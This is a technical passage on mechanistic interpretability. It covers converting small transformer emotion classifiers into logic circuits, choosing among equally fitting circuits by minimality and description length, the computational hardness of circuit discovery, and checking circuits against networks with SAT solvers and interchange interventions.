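Errors add instead of compounding in any chain of functions, converted in any order, including the forests that Brudermueller and colleagues fitted to single neurons. The preprint attributes this to the way it defines the states, but the same proof works without that definition. The definition is still useful because it ignores differences that later blocks don't use, which makes the individual errors smaller.

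The sum can also be too large to be informative, because a block fails as soon as one token gets a wrong state that matters. Barbieri and colleagues counted an average of 27 tokens per tweet in this dataset, using a tokenizer similar to GPT-2's. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a wrong state, a block would fail on 24% of tweets, and the bound for five such blocks would be almost 120%. Li and colleagues do not report the measured error of any block or compare their order of conversion with another.

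With one to three blocks replaced, the networks were slightly more accurate than the originals, at 75.2–75.7% against 74.7% for DistilGPT2 and 77.9–78.6% against 77.8% for BERT. The largest gain is about 14 tweets out of 1,421, which is within sampling error. These partly converted networks agreed with the originals on 82–91% of tweets for DistilGPT2 and 88–93% for BERT. Replacing each further block lowered both accuracy and agreement.

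### Accuracy, agreement and size

The dataset has 3,257 tweets for training, 374 for validation and 1,421 for testing. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model, a linear classifier that adds up one weight per word piece and ignores the order of the pieces. The circuit figures are averages and standard deviations over three runs of the conversion.

| | DistilGPT2: accuracy | DistilGPT2: agreement | BERT: accuracy | BERT: agreement |
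|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 74.7% | 100% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Circuit with score comparison | 66.5 ± 1.3% | 69.5 ± 1.2% | 70.0 ± 0.5% | 71.1 ± 0.7% |
| Circuit with learned selection rules | 57.4 ± 2.5% | 59.7 ± 2.9% | 63.7 ± 1.2% | 64.2 ± 1.2% |
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

With score comparison, the BERT circuit is clearly more accurate than the bag of words. The DistilGPT2 circuit leads by 2.5 points, or about 36 tweets, but this lead is less certain because each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. The all-rules version is 6.6 points worse than the bag of words on DistilGPT2 and level with it on BERT. It also agrees with the network less often than the bag of words does, though the difference is clear only on DistilGPT2. Anyone who wants a readable description of these networks would therefore do at least as well with a list of word weights.

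Li and colleagues argue that the circuit can express combinations and negations of words, which a bag of words can't, but much simpler models than the circuit can also use short phrases such as "not happy". Barbieri and colleagues tested a linear classifier that uses sequences of words and characters. It scored 64.7 on this task, while RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, scored 76.1. These are F1 scores averaged over the four classes, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies above. Li and colleagues didn't include such a classifier in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of the circuit's lead depends on attention.

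*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires much closer agreement with the original network. It rewrites a small attention network as a program in a language whose operations mirror attention. The program matches the network exactly if linear operations can replace the network's normalisation steps, but it is enormous. Huang and colleagues then prune the program and accept the result only if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. None of the complete tweet circuits would meet this requirement. Huang and colleagues' networks had much tidier tasks, though, such as copying a sequence or counting brackets, and decompilation failed for networks that did not generalise to longer inputs.

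The circuits with score comparison take 47.9 Mbit for DistilGPT2 and 29.6 Mbit for BERT, compared with 655 and 876 Mbit for the networks at eight bits per parameter. The circuits' sizes mostly reflect vocabulary, because the table of starting states accounts for 99% of the DistilGPT2 circuit and 97% of the BERT circuit. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 word pieces and BERT's has about 30,000. The BERT circuit has more logic, with 476,916 literals compared with 240,439 for DistilGPT2. The rule-based versions need about half as many literals but take 67.7 and 69.2 Mbit, because Li and colleagues store the selection rules as complete tables.

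### Tweets from other tasks

Li and colleagues also measured agreement on 2,000 tweets from the benchmark's other tasks, which include irony and hate speech.

| Agreement with the network | DistilGPT2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit with score comparison | 62.1 ± 1.3% | 59.1 ± 2.4% |
| Circuit with learned selection rules | 46.9 ± 1.9% | 48.6 ± 6.6% |
| Bag of words | 42.8% | 46.3% |

On these tweets, the score-comparison circuit's lead over the bag of words grows from 4 to 19 points for DistilGPT2 and from 6 to 13 points for BERT. This is the best evidence in the preprint that the circuits capture something about the networks beyond the vocabulary of the training tweets. Part of the reason may be that the circuit's input table covers every word piece, while the bag of words learned nothing about word pieces absent from its roughly 3,000 training tweets. Even so, the circuits disagree with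 the networks on about 40% of these tweets. The tweets have no emotion labels, so accuracy on them is unknown.

### Leaving out the network's mistakes

All the circuits above learned only from training tweets that the network labels correctly, 3,032 for DistilGPT2 and 2,695 for BERT. Li and colleagues reason that a small circuit would waste some of its capacity copying the network's mistakes, which don't carry over to new tweets. To test this, they repeated the conversion once with all 3,257 tweets and the network's labels. The next table shows the effect of leaving out the mistakes, in percentage points.

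| | Accuracy | Agreement, test tweets | Agreement, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2, score comparison | +2.3 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| DistilGPT2, learned rules | −2.3 | +1.3 | −2.2 |
| BERT, score comparison | +1.3 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| BERT, learned rules | +2.6 | +1.7 | +4.6 |

On the test tweets, seven of the eight changes are improvements, but each comes from a single run, and most are no larger than twice the standard deviation between runs. On tweets from other tasks, leaving out the mistakes lowered agreement in three of four cases, so the filter may help the circuit agree with the network only on tweets similar to those in training.

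The filter also removes every example of the network's mistakes, which auditors often want to find. The circuit is therefore built only from tweets that the network labels correctly. The figures for DistilGPT2 with score comparison imply that the circuit repeats at most 56% of the network's mistakes on the test tweets.

### Reading one decision

Li and colleagues trace one test tweet through the DistilGPT2 circuit with score comparison. It reads "So exhausted I could cry" and ends with an emoji of a loudly crying face, which the tokenizer splits into two tokens. The correct label is sadness, and the circuit chooses it by 1,909 votes over joy. Of the 2,475 bits that can vote, 73 are on. The three strongest are:

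| Bit of the final token | Votes for sadness | Votes for joy |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 selects a key in state A | +127 | −57 |
| Head 0 selects at least two keys in state B | +94 | −53 |
| Head 8 selects a key in state A | +82 | −58 |

The key in state A is the last token of the emoji. It entered that state in the block before, through a rule with five conditions:

- Head 8 selects a key in state C.
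- Head 11 selects a key in state C.
- Head 10 selects a key in state D.
- Some head selects a key with code X.
- Head 4 selects no key in state E.

In this tweet the key in state C is "cry", though the state also covers word pieces such as "miss", "dep" (as in "depression") and "xiety" (as in "anxiety"). State D belongs to the emoji, and code X belongs to "exhausted", "feel" and "miss". So the emoji counts towards sadness partly because it follows "cry" and "exhausted".

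This account is plausible but covers a small part of the decision. The three bits contribute 471 votes to the lead over joy. The other 1,438 come from the remaining 70 bits and the constants of the two classes, so sadness would still outscore joy without the three bits. States C, D and E also depend on rules in the four blocks below, and explaining why head 8 selects "cry" requires the score tables. The preprint gives no meaning for states B and E. The example also does not show that the relation between the words was necessary, since "exhausted" and "cry" suggest sadness on their own and Li and colleagues do not report the bag of words' answer.

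A person can check each step of this trace, which is impossible with millions of weights, but can do so without understanding it. A name for a state would only summarise the tokens that reach it, as with the components of Snyder and Vishwanath's digit circuits. User studies suggest that the amount of material also matters. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites findings that the size of rules and the repetition of terms affect how quickly, accurately and confidently people work with them. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) includes intermediate concepts among the properties that may make rules harder to follow, and every state in the circuit is an unnamed intermediate concept. The explanation of a single tweet has 73 active bits, which makes it much longer than the tweet.

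Rules can refer more directly to words if they describe less of the network. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) explains single features of attention heads in GPT-2 small. For example, one first-layer feature is active at the word "then" if "If" appeared earlier. About 100 rules describe most features well, but the rules fit worse in later layers, and together they do not form a classifier that could replace the network.

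### Estimated speed and untested uses

Li and colleagues estimate that the DistilGPT2 circuit would take 1.1 to 1.9 microseconds per tweet on an FPGA card, compared with the 0.89 milliseconds they measured for the network on a fast GPU with optimised software. They based the circuit estimate on logic synthesis and an assumed clock speed, without running place-and-route, the step that positions the gates and wires on the chip. Nobody has yet timed the circuit on a board. Splitting a tweet into tokens would take an estimated 1 to 2 milliseconds on the processors of a palm-sized board, so the circuit would have no speed advantage there unless the tokens were produced elsewhere.

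The hardware description gave the same labels as the software circuit on all 1,421 test tweets. This "bit-exact" match is between two versions of the circuit, so it does not mean that the circuit matches the network.

The preprint, dated November 2026, is labelled a preliminary version. Its title mentions merging states as in a state machine, but Li and colleagues leave applying this to the finished circuit as the next step. They expect the method to extend to language models that generate text. Such a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, whereas these circuits choose once among four labels.

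## Choosing among circuits that fit equally well

An exact conversion determines which function the circuit must compute, but many different circuits compute that function. When a surrogate is fitted to a sample, the function itself is also undetermined. With 16 input bits, the truth table has 65,536 rows, and a sample of 1,000 examples fixes at most 1,000 of them, so at least 2^64,536 functions fit the sample perfectly. Anyone who presents a single circuit has therefore selected it from many candidates, either deliberately or through a program's defaults.

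### Many explanations of one XOR network

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations fit a network equally well, using networks small enough to search completely. One of their networks computes XOR, whose truth table has four rows, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each subnetwork's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total.

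The two-neuron XOR network from the first section shows where such readings come from. Its first neuron outputs the number of input bits that are 1, and its second outputs 1 only if both bits are 1. The first neuron is an OR gate if a positive output stands for the bit 1, and an OR followed by a NOT if it stands for 0. The second can likewise be an AND, or an AND followed by a NOT. Each of the four combinations gives the right label with either of two final gates, because the second neuron is never on while the first is off. For example, if x is the OR bit and y the AND bit, both "x AND NOT y" and "x XOR y" work. The network, with only two hidden neurons, therefore has eight readings.

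Wider networks have far more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the number, presumably because fewer neurons were unused. The problem also occurs outside logic puzzles. A network that tells handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 suitable subnetworks.

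### Four meanings of "smallest"

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimality, which complicates the obvious approach of keeping the smallest subnetwork. Its example is a network of six nodes whose outputs are joined by XOR.

| Node | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 |

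The XOR of a bit with itself is 0, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the network outputs x₂. Deleting a node leaves it out of the XOR. Of the 64 subsets of nodes, 16 still output x₂ on every input. Adding one more node of any of these types would double that number to 32, which helps explain why the count rises so quickly with width.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
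| Quasi-minimal | deleting at least one particular node breaks it | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | deleting any single node breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | deleting any group of nodes breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no working subset has fewer nodes | v1 |

(Hadad and colleagues illustrate the first kind with v1 to v5, but that subset is also locally minimal.)

Many search programs delete one node at a time and keep each deletion that leaves the output unchanged. On this network, such a program deletes v6 and then stops, because any further single deletion changes the output. It keeps five nodes, although v1 alone is enough. Deleting v2 and v3 together would leave the output unchanged, but the program only tests single deletions. Hadad and colleagues prove that this search always reaches a subset-minimal result if adding nodes can never break a working subnetwork.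 That condition fails here because v1 works alone but not with v2. Even a subset-minimal result, such as v2 with v4, can be larger than necessary.

The smallest set of input bits sufficient to determine the answer is easier to identify, provided that every combination of inputs can occur. Simas (2026) proves in *Less Is Harder Than More* that there is then exactly one such set, made up of every input that can change the answer while the others stay fixed. If some combinations are missing, there may be several smallest sets. For example, if only 00 and 11 occur and they have different labels, either bit is enough.

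The size of the smallest set can also depend on the range of inputs. Simas examined a decision tree that classifies digits from sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve the tree's answers on 510 distinct test inputs, but fifteen were needed to preserve them on all 4.3 billion possible combinations. Removing the five blocks not needed for the test inputs would therefore change some of the tree's answers, but an auditor who checked only those inputs would not notice.

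### Adding up bits for gates and errors

So far the candidates all fit perfectly. If a larger circuit makes fewer errors than a smaller one, choosing between them requires a way to weigh gates against errors. The minimum description length principle measures both in bits. Suppose a sender must transmit the labels of 1,000 examples to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit a circuit, followed by a list of the examples it gets wrong. The principle selects the circuit that makes this two-part message shortest.

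For a circuit with 16 inputs and g two-input gates, a simple code uses 4 bits to name each gate's type, since there are 16 types. It also has to name the sources of the gate's two inputs. Each source is one of the 16 inputs or g gates, so the total per gate is

4 + 2 log₂(16 + g) bits.

The list of errors takes about 10 bits for their number, plus the logarithm of the number of ways to choose that many examples from 1,000. (Stating g itself takes a few more bits, which the table leaves out.)

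| Circuit | Bits for gates | Bits for errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gates, 20 errors | 37 | 148 | 185 |
| 30 gates, no errors | 451 | 10 | 461 |
| 3 gates, 100 errors | 37 | 474 | 512 |

Sending the labels without any circuit takes 1,000 bits, so all three circuits shorten the message. The three-gate circuit gives a shorter message than the perfect one if it makes at most 84 errors, so it is the better choice at 20 errors but not at 100. At 20 errors, adding a fourth gate takes about 13 bits and each error it corrects saves between 5 and 6, so the gate has to correct at least three errors to shorten the message.

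More data favours larger circuits. If there are 10,000 examples and the three-gate circuit still gets 2% of them wrong, its message grows to about 1,460 bits. The perfect circuit's message stays at about 465 bits, so the perfect circuit is now clearly preferred.

The labels can be the correct ones or the network's outputs. If they are the network's outputs, the errors are inputs on which the circuit and the network disagree, and the principle selects a surrogate that describes the network. The circuit with the shortest message may or may not be the one that predicts new data best.

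### How the gate set decides the winner

The parity of ten bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Nine XOR gates can compute it, but a sum of products needs 512 products of ten literals each, because changing any bit changes the output, so no two rows of the truth table can be merged. Parity is therefore one of the most complicated functions of ten bits if only sums of products are considered, but one of the simplest if XOR gates are allowed.

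Other functions reverse the comparison. The OR of ten bits is about as simple as a sum of products can be. Another standard form joins ANDs of unnegated inputs with XOR, so "a OR b" becomes a XOR b XOR (a AND b). In this form, the parity of ten bits has ten terms, while their OR has 1,023.

These huge gaps arise because both forms restrict how gates can be connected. Without such restrictions, the gate set matters less. An XOR gate can be replaced by a NOT and a total of three AND and OR gates, so the 9 XORs in the parity circuit become 27 ANDs and ORs, plus the NOTs. Switching between any two complete gate sets changes the size of the smallest circuit by at most a constant factor, since each gate in one set has a fixed replacement in the other.

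A constant factor can still change which candidate is smaller. Suppose one has five XOR gates and another has ten AND gates. The first is smaller if XOR counts as one gate, but if each XOR takes three gates, the first has 15 and the second is smaller. If one candidate has 20 gates and the other has 2,000, the first is smaller under either way of counting.

Someone could also invent a gate that computes a favourite circuit in one step, reducing that circuit to size one. Comparing sizes is therefore meaningful only if the gate set was fixed before anyone saw the candidates, or if the message includes the definitions of any new gates.

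### Gates, literals, depth and bits

Gate count, number of literals, depth and description length are all used to measure readability. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The next table gives all four measures for ten-bit parity, using two-input gates and the code above with ten inputs instead of 16.

| Circuit for ten-bit parity | Gates | Literals | Depth | Bits |
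|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of XORs | 9 | 10 | 9 | 112 |
| Balanced tree of XORs | 9 | 10 | 4 | 112 |
| Sum of products, no shared gates | 5,119 | 5,120 | 13 | about 147,000 |

The truth table takes only 1,024 bits, so the sum of products is a far longer description than the table it is supposed to condense.

Gate count measures how many steps a person has to trace, although an XOR counts the same as an AND even though it is harder to follow. Literal count measures the length of the written formula, so a part that appears twice counts twice. The parity of eight bits, built from ANDs, ORs and NOTs, takes 21 ANDs and ORs if gates can share results, but needs 64 literals as a formula. Readers will care more about gates if they can name the shared parts, and more about literals if they have to read the formula straight through.

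Depth counts how many intermediate results build on one another. Of the four measures, only depth separates the chain from the balanced tree, and by this measure the tree is simpler. Yet the chain is arguably easier to explain, since it keeps a running parity down the list. Depth is more useful for estimating a chip's delay than for predicting how well a person will follow the logic.

Bits are the only measure that puts size and errors on one scale, but the total can hide the size of the part that a person wants to read. In Li and colleagues' tweet circuits, for example, halving the logic would barely change the total, because the vocabulary table makes up most of it. None of the four measures, as defined here, accounts for repetition. "Is the number of ones odd?" describes parity for any number of bits, yet all the figures for the XOR chain grow with the input. A code with an instruction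 for repeating a gate would capture this, but someone would have to justify adding that instruction.

### Short descriptions of a network's weights

Researchers also apply the principle to networks without converting them into gates. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long list and write it as a sum of components, each of which is a list of the same length. They train the components to meet three conditions:

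- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: on any input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output. The program estimates how much each component influences the output, adds up only the most influential ones, and penalises any difference from the original output.
- Simplicity: the components in use have low rank. A matrix of rank one is the product of a single column and a single row, so if it has 100 rows and 100 columns, 200 numbers describe it instead of 10,000.

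A layer that doubles each of its two inputs has a weight matrix with the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). This matrix is the sum of a component that doubles the first input and a component that doubles the second. It is also the sum of a matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and a matrix with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). All four components have rank one. If only one input is nonzero at a time, describing the layer's computation takes one component per example with the first pair and both components with the second. If the two inputs are always equal or opposite, the reverse is true. The shortest description therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

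Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks with known mechanisms, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons. The method recovered the mechanisms with small errors.

A successor method handles a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into rank-one components and train a second network to predict which components matter for a given input. They also point out that using few components per input is not enough. One could invent a component for each training example that reproduces the network's output on that example alone, then add a last component so that they all sum to the original weights. Each example would need only one component, but the set would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network works.

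To exclude such lookup tables, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same when they remove any combination of the supposedly unimportant components, fully or partly. During training, a program searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most. A lookup table would fail this test because components made for other examples would interfere whenever they were left in.

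The language model meets this requirement only partly. The divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Removing the wrong combination of pieces that the method labels unimportant can therefore still change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness should be required, because random interference between inactive pieces could then rule out descriptions that most people would accept. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

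They also ask which description should be short. Sparse autoencoders shorten the description of a network's activity, and their own method shortens the description of the weights it uses on an input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, meaning the steps that turn the input into the output. They regard the length of the weight description as a proxy for this, and call a general measure of computational simplicity an open problem. Logic circuits avoid part of the difficulty because the gates are the computation and can be counted, but someone still has to choose the gate set.

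### Surprise accounting

In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, proposes a similar sum for judging explanations. It has two terms, both in bits: the number of free choices in the explanation that had to come out right, and how improbable the observed behaviour remains given the explanation.

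The worked example is a circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs with eight input bits. The top and bottom halves each combine all eight bits through seven gates, and a final OR joins them. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 inputs, which looks like a remarkable coincidence.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
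| Also, the NOTs in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each TRUE output carries one bit of surprise, the same as a fair coin toss. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three of the four rows of its truth table, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, per input. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes one bit, because ARC assumes that every gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR.

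The pattern of NOTs takes 15 more bits to describe and saves 15.08, so on its own it is barely worth mentioning. It becomes useful with the last observation, that the bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half. For example, if the top half were just "a AND b", the bottom half would be "NOT a OR NOT b". The OR of any statement and its negation is always true, so this explanation also proves the output, whereas the two before it only make that output more likely.

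The two-part code would select a different circuit for the same 256 outputs, one that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit is the best description of the behaviour, but it does not explain why the gates in the given circuit produce it. Surprise accounting keeps the given circuit and compares explanations of it.

It also suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC argues that there is no reason to expect one when the total matches the amount of optimisation behind a behaviour. Here, the circuit's designer chose the top half at random, then copied and negated it, so the 23 bits match the choices that this construction fixed. By the same standard, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of facts that a network has memorised, unless another explanation gives a lower total.

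The totals depend on which alternatives are assumed to be possible, much as description length depends on the gate set. If all 16 types of two-input gate had been equally likely, identifying the final gate as OR would have taken four bits instead of one. The right set of alternatives is much less clear for a trained network.

### The difficulty of finding small subnetworks

Finding the smallest subnetwork is hard, as logic minimisation is, even with an agreed measure of size. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the problem of finding a subnetwork of a fully connected network that reproduces the full network's output on its own.

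| Task | For one given input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a subnetwork of at most a given size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count such subnetworks | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal subnetwork | polynomial time | open |

The task for one input can be translated into a satisfiability problem, which solvers often handle well in practice. The task for all inputs belongs to a class, Σ₂ᵖ, that is probably harder, because even checking a candidate means ruling out a disagreement on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that the task remains hard for shallow networks and that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a result close to the smallest size. These are worst-case results, so trained networks could be easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest otherwise.

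A quasi-minimal subnetwork is easy to find for one input if the full network gives the right output and the network with every neuron deleted does not. A program lists the neurons in some order and deletes the first half. If the output is still right, it deletes more of the list, and otherwise it restores some. It halves the range left to search each time until it finds a neuron whose deletion breaks a working subnetwork. This takes about 20 checks for a network with a million neurons. The resulting subnetwork has one neuron known to be essential and possibly many that are superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular programs for finding subnetworks mostly solve this easier problem, which would explain why their results vary so much.

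To find out how far a result is from the smallest possible, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of parts, at least one of which must be in every working subnetwork. Provided that adding parts never breaks a working subnetwork, the size of the smallest collection with a member from every known blocking set is a lower bound on the size of any working subnetwork. If that collection itself works, it is the smallest working subnetwork. In some of their experiments, the one-at-a-time search found a subnetwork whose size matched the lower bound, so no smaller one could work.

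They also compared two ways of deciding whether a deletion is harmless. On MNIST networks, testing deletions on sample images took 0.3 seconds and left 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19% of the resulting subnetworks stayed close to the network's scores under every small change to those images. When a verifier had to prove this closeness before each deletion, all the subnetworks stayed close, but the process took about ten minutes and left 15.8 neurons on average. The difference of about three neurons suggests that the faster method deleted some that the network needs.

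Even for a readable model, the shortest explanation of a label can also be hard to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) considers the smallest set of input bits whose values fix the label. Deciding whether such a set of a given size exists takes polynomial time for a threshold neuron, but is NP-complete for a decision tree and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for a network with several layers.

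### When the simplest circuit is not the network's own

Critics of the principle object that simplicity cannot single out one explanation even if the search succeeds, partly because circuits can tie. For example, XOR can be written as "(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)" or as "(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)". Both take three ANDs as an AND-inverter graph, so gate count does not favour either. A tie-breaking rule could select one, but only by convention.

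The more serious reason is that ordinary training reduces errors without minimising gates, so a network may not work in the simplest way. In Hadad and colleagues' six-node example, v1 alone is the smallest subnetwork that gives the right output on every input. But if someone forces v2 to 0, v3 no longer cancels out and the network outputs x₁ XOR x₂, although an explanation that includes only v1 predicts no change.

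One reply is to test explanations by intervening in this way, and to use simplicity only to choose among those that pass. In the example, the one-node account fails the test, and a longer account that includes the cancelling nodes passes. Such causal tests rule out some explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could still match the same network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of its activity.

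Another reply is that many purposes don't require a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for an explanation to predict a network's behaviour and allow people to control it. An auditor who wants to know whether a higher income can ever turn an approval into a refusal will get the same answer from every exact circuit, however its gates are arranged. An engineer can choose the circuit that takes the least computation to run. Someone who plans to edit the network also needs the explanation to predict what the edit will do.

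This second reply is weaker for surrogates, since two circuits of equal size can fit the same sample and give different labels elsewhere. For instance, the circuits "a OR b" and "a OR c" have one gate each and fit a sample equally well if it contains neither 010 nor 001 (the values of a, b and c). But a solver can find an input on which the two circuits differ, and running the network on that input eliminates at least one of them.

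## Checking that the circuit follows the network

Comparing candidate circuits with one another can eliminate some of them, but the last one left may still differ from the network. The weakest checks compare the circuit's labels with the network's on a sample of inputs. Stronger checks cover every input, or also compare the internal computations of the two.

### Agreement on a sample

If a circuit and a network give the same label on 1,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of all inputs. If they disagreed on 0.3%, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 1,000 inputs would be (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. For n inputs without a disagreement, the limit is about 3/n. The same limit applies to how often a truth-table row occurs if it is missing from n examples.

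| Disagreements in 1,000 inputs | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.7% |

These limits assume that nobody used the inputs to fit or choose the circuit. If someone tests 20 circuits on the same 1,000 inputs and keeps one that matches the network on all of them, the limit for that circuit doubles to 0.6%.

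The limits also apply only to inputs from the same source as the sample. Suppose the circuit differs from the network only when 20 particular bits are all 1. Random bits meet that condition about once in a million inputs, so a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, but some users may send such inputs every day. A change of source can matter a lot in practice. The tweet circuits, for example, matched their networks less often on tweets from other tasks.

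High agreement can also be trivial. If a network labels 97% of emails "not spam", a circuit that always outputs "not spam" agrees with it 97% of the time. Measuring agreement separately for each label reveals the problem, because the circuit never agrees with the network on the other 3%.

### Proving agreement on every input

If the network is also available as logic gates, a satisfiability (SAT) solver can check whether the circuit matches it on every input. Both circuits receive the same input bits, and an XOR gate compares their outputs. If there are several output bits, each pair gets its own XOR, and an OR combines the results. The combined circuit, called a miter, outputs 1 exactly when the two circuits differ. The solver searches for an input that makes the miter output 1. If it proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent. Otherwise, it returns an input on which they differ.

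For example, a OR (b AND c) might be shortened to "a". The miter of these two circuits outputs 1 only when a is 0 and b and c are both 1, so the solver returns 011. If b and c can never both be 1, adding the condition NOT (b AND c) leaves no solution, and the shorter circuit passes. The proof then depends on real inputs meeting that condition.

The search is easier if the two circuits have matching parts, because the solver can prove small parts equal and use those results in the rest of the proof. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) notes that logic synthesis often hides these matches. Simplifying an extracted circuit to make it readable can therefore also make it harder to verify. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), a baseline solver solved only four of eight validation problems about whether two circuits for an algorithm were equivalent.

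Results on related tasks suggest rough limits for exact checks on neural networks in 2025 and 2026:

| Network | Practical exact check |
|---|---|
| Up to about 30 input bits | Run every input, which takes 18 minutes at a million inputs per second |
| Neurons with at most about 15 input bits each | Compare each neuron's truth table with its gates |
| A few hundred binary neurons with many inputs | SAT solver or decision diagram, with frequent failures |
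| Small ReLU network with up to about five real-valued inputs | List all regions and compare the labels in each |
| Language model | None |

Multiplication is a major obstacle to checking larger ReLU networks, because proving that two differently built multipliers are equivalent is a classic hard problem for SAT solvers. In *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2019) compiled MNIST networks with 335,114 parameters into gates by rounding the weights to eight bits and the activations to 16. Each circuit had 35 to 52 million gates, mostly for arithmetic.

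Even small networks can be hard to check. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) turns logical formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses becomes a network with 300 hidden neurons, and verifying that network is as hard as solving the formula.

Most surrogate circuits fail a full equivalence check, often on the first few inputs. A narrower check is more useful for these circuits, such as whether the circuit and the network ever differ on loan applicants above a certain income.

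### Swapping values inside the network

Two systems can give the same label on every input and still work differently, which matters to anyone who plans to edit the network. The usual test is an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record an intermediate value.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but replace that value with the recorded one.
3. Do the same in the circuit, using the value that is supposed to correspond.
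4. Compare the two labels.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs with matching labels. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that computes a AND b. Its label is True if the outputs of its two hidden neurons add up to more than 1.

| a | b | First neuron: 0.45a + 0.05b | Second neuron: 0.05a + 0.5b | Sum | Label |
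|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 | False |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | False |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |

The circuit is a single AND gate, and the hypothesis is that the first neuron carries a and the second carries b. One test runs the network on 01 but replaces the first neuron's value with its value from a run on 10. The gate then receives two 1s and outputs 1, but the neurons add up to 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network's label is False. There are 32 such interventions, because there are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two neurons to swap. The network and the gate agree on 26 of them, an accuracy of 81.25%.

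That figure is less impressive than it looks, because only eight of the 32 swaps change the gate's output and a network that ignored every swap would score 75%. This network matches the gate on only four of those eight. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for one step on a swap of this kind, which raised the score to 100% and left the four ordinary labels unchanged.

Simplifying an exact circuit can also make it fail an intervention test. The earlier neuron h = a OR (b AND c) sends its output only to a gate that computes h AND NOT a, so replacing h with "b AND c" changes no label. But suppose we copy the value of h from a run on input 100 into a run on 000. In the network, the copied value is 1 and changes the final output to 1, while in the simplified circuit the copied value is 0 and the output stays 0. Intervention tests should therefore come before this kind of simplification.

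Some failed swaps don't affect ordinary use of the network. No input to the AND network produces the values 0.45 and 0.5 together, so this failure matters little unless someone edits one of the neurons and relies on the circuit to predict the result.

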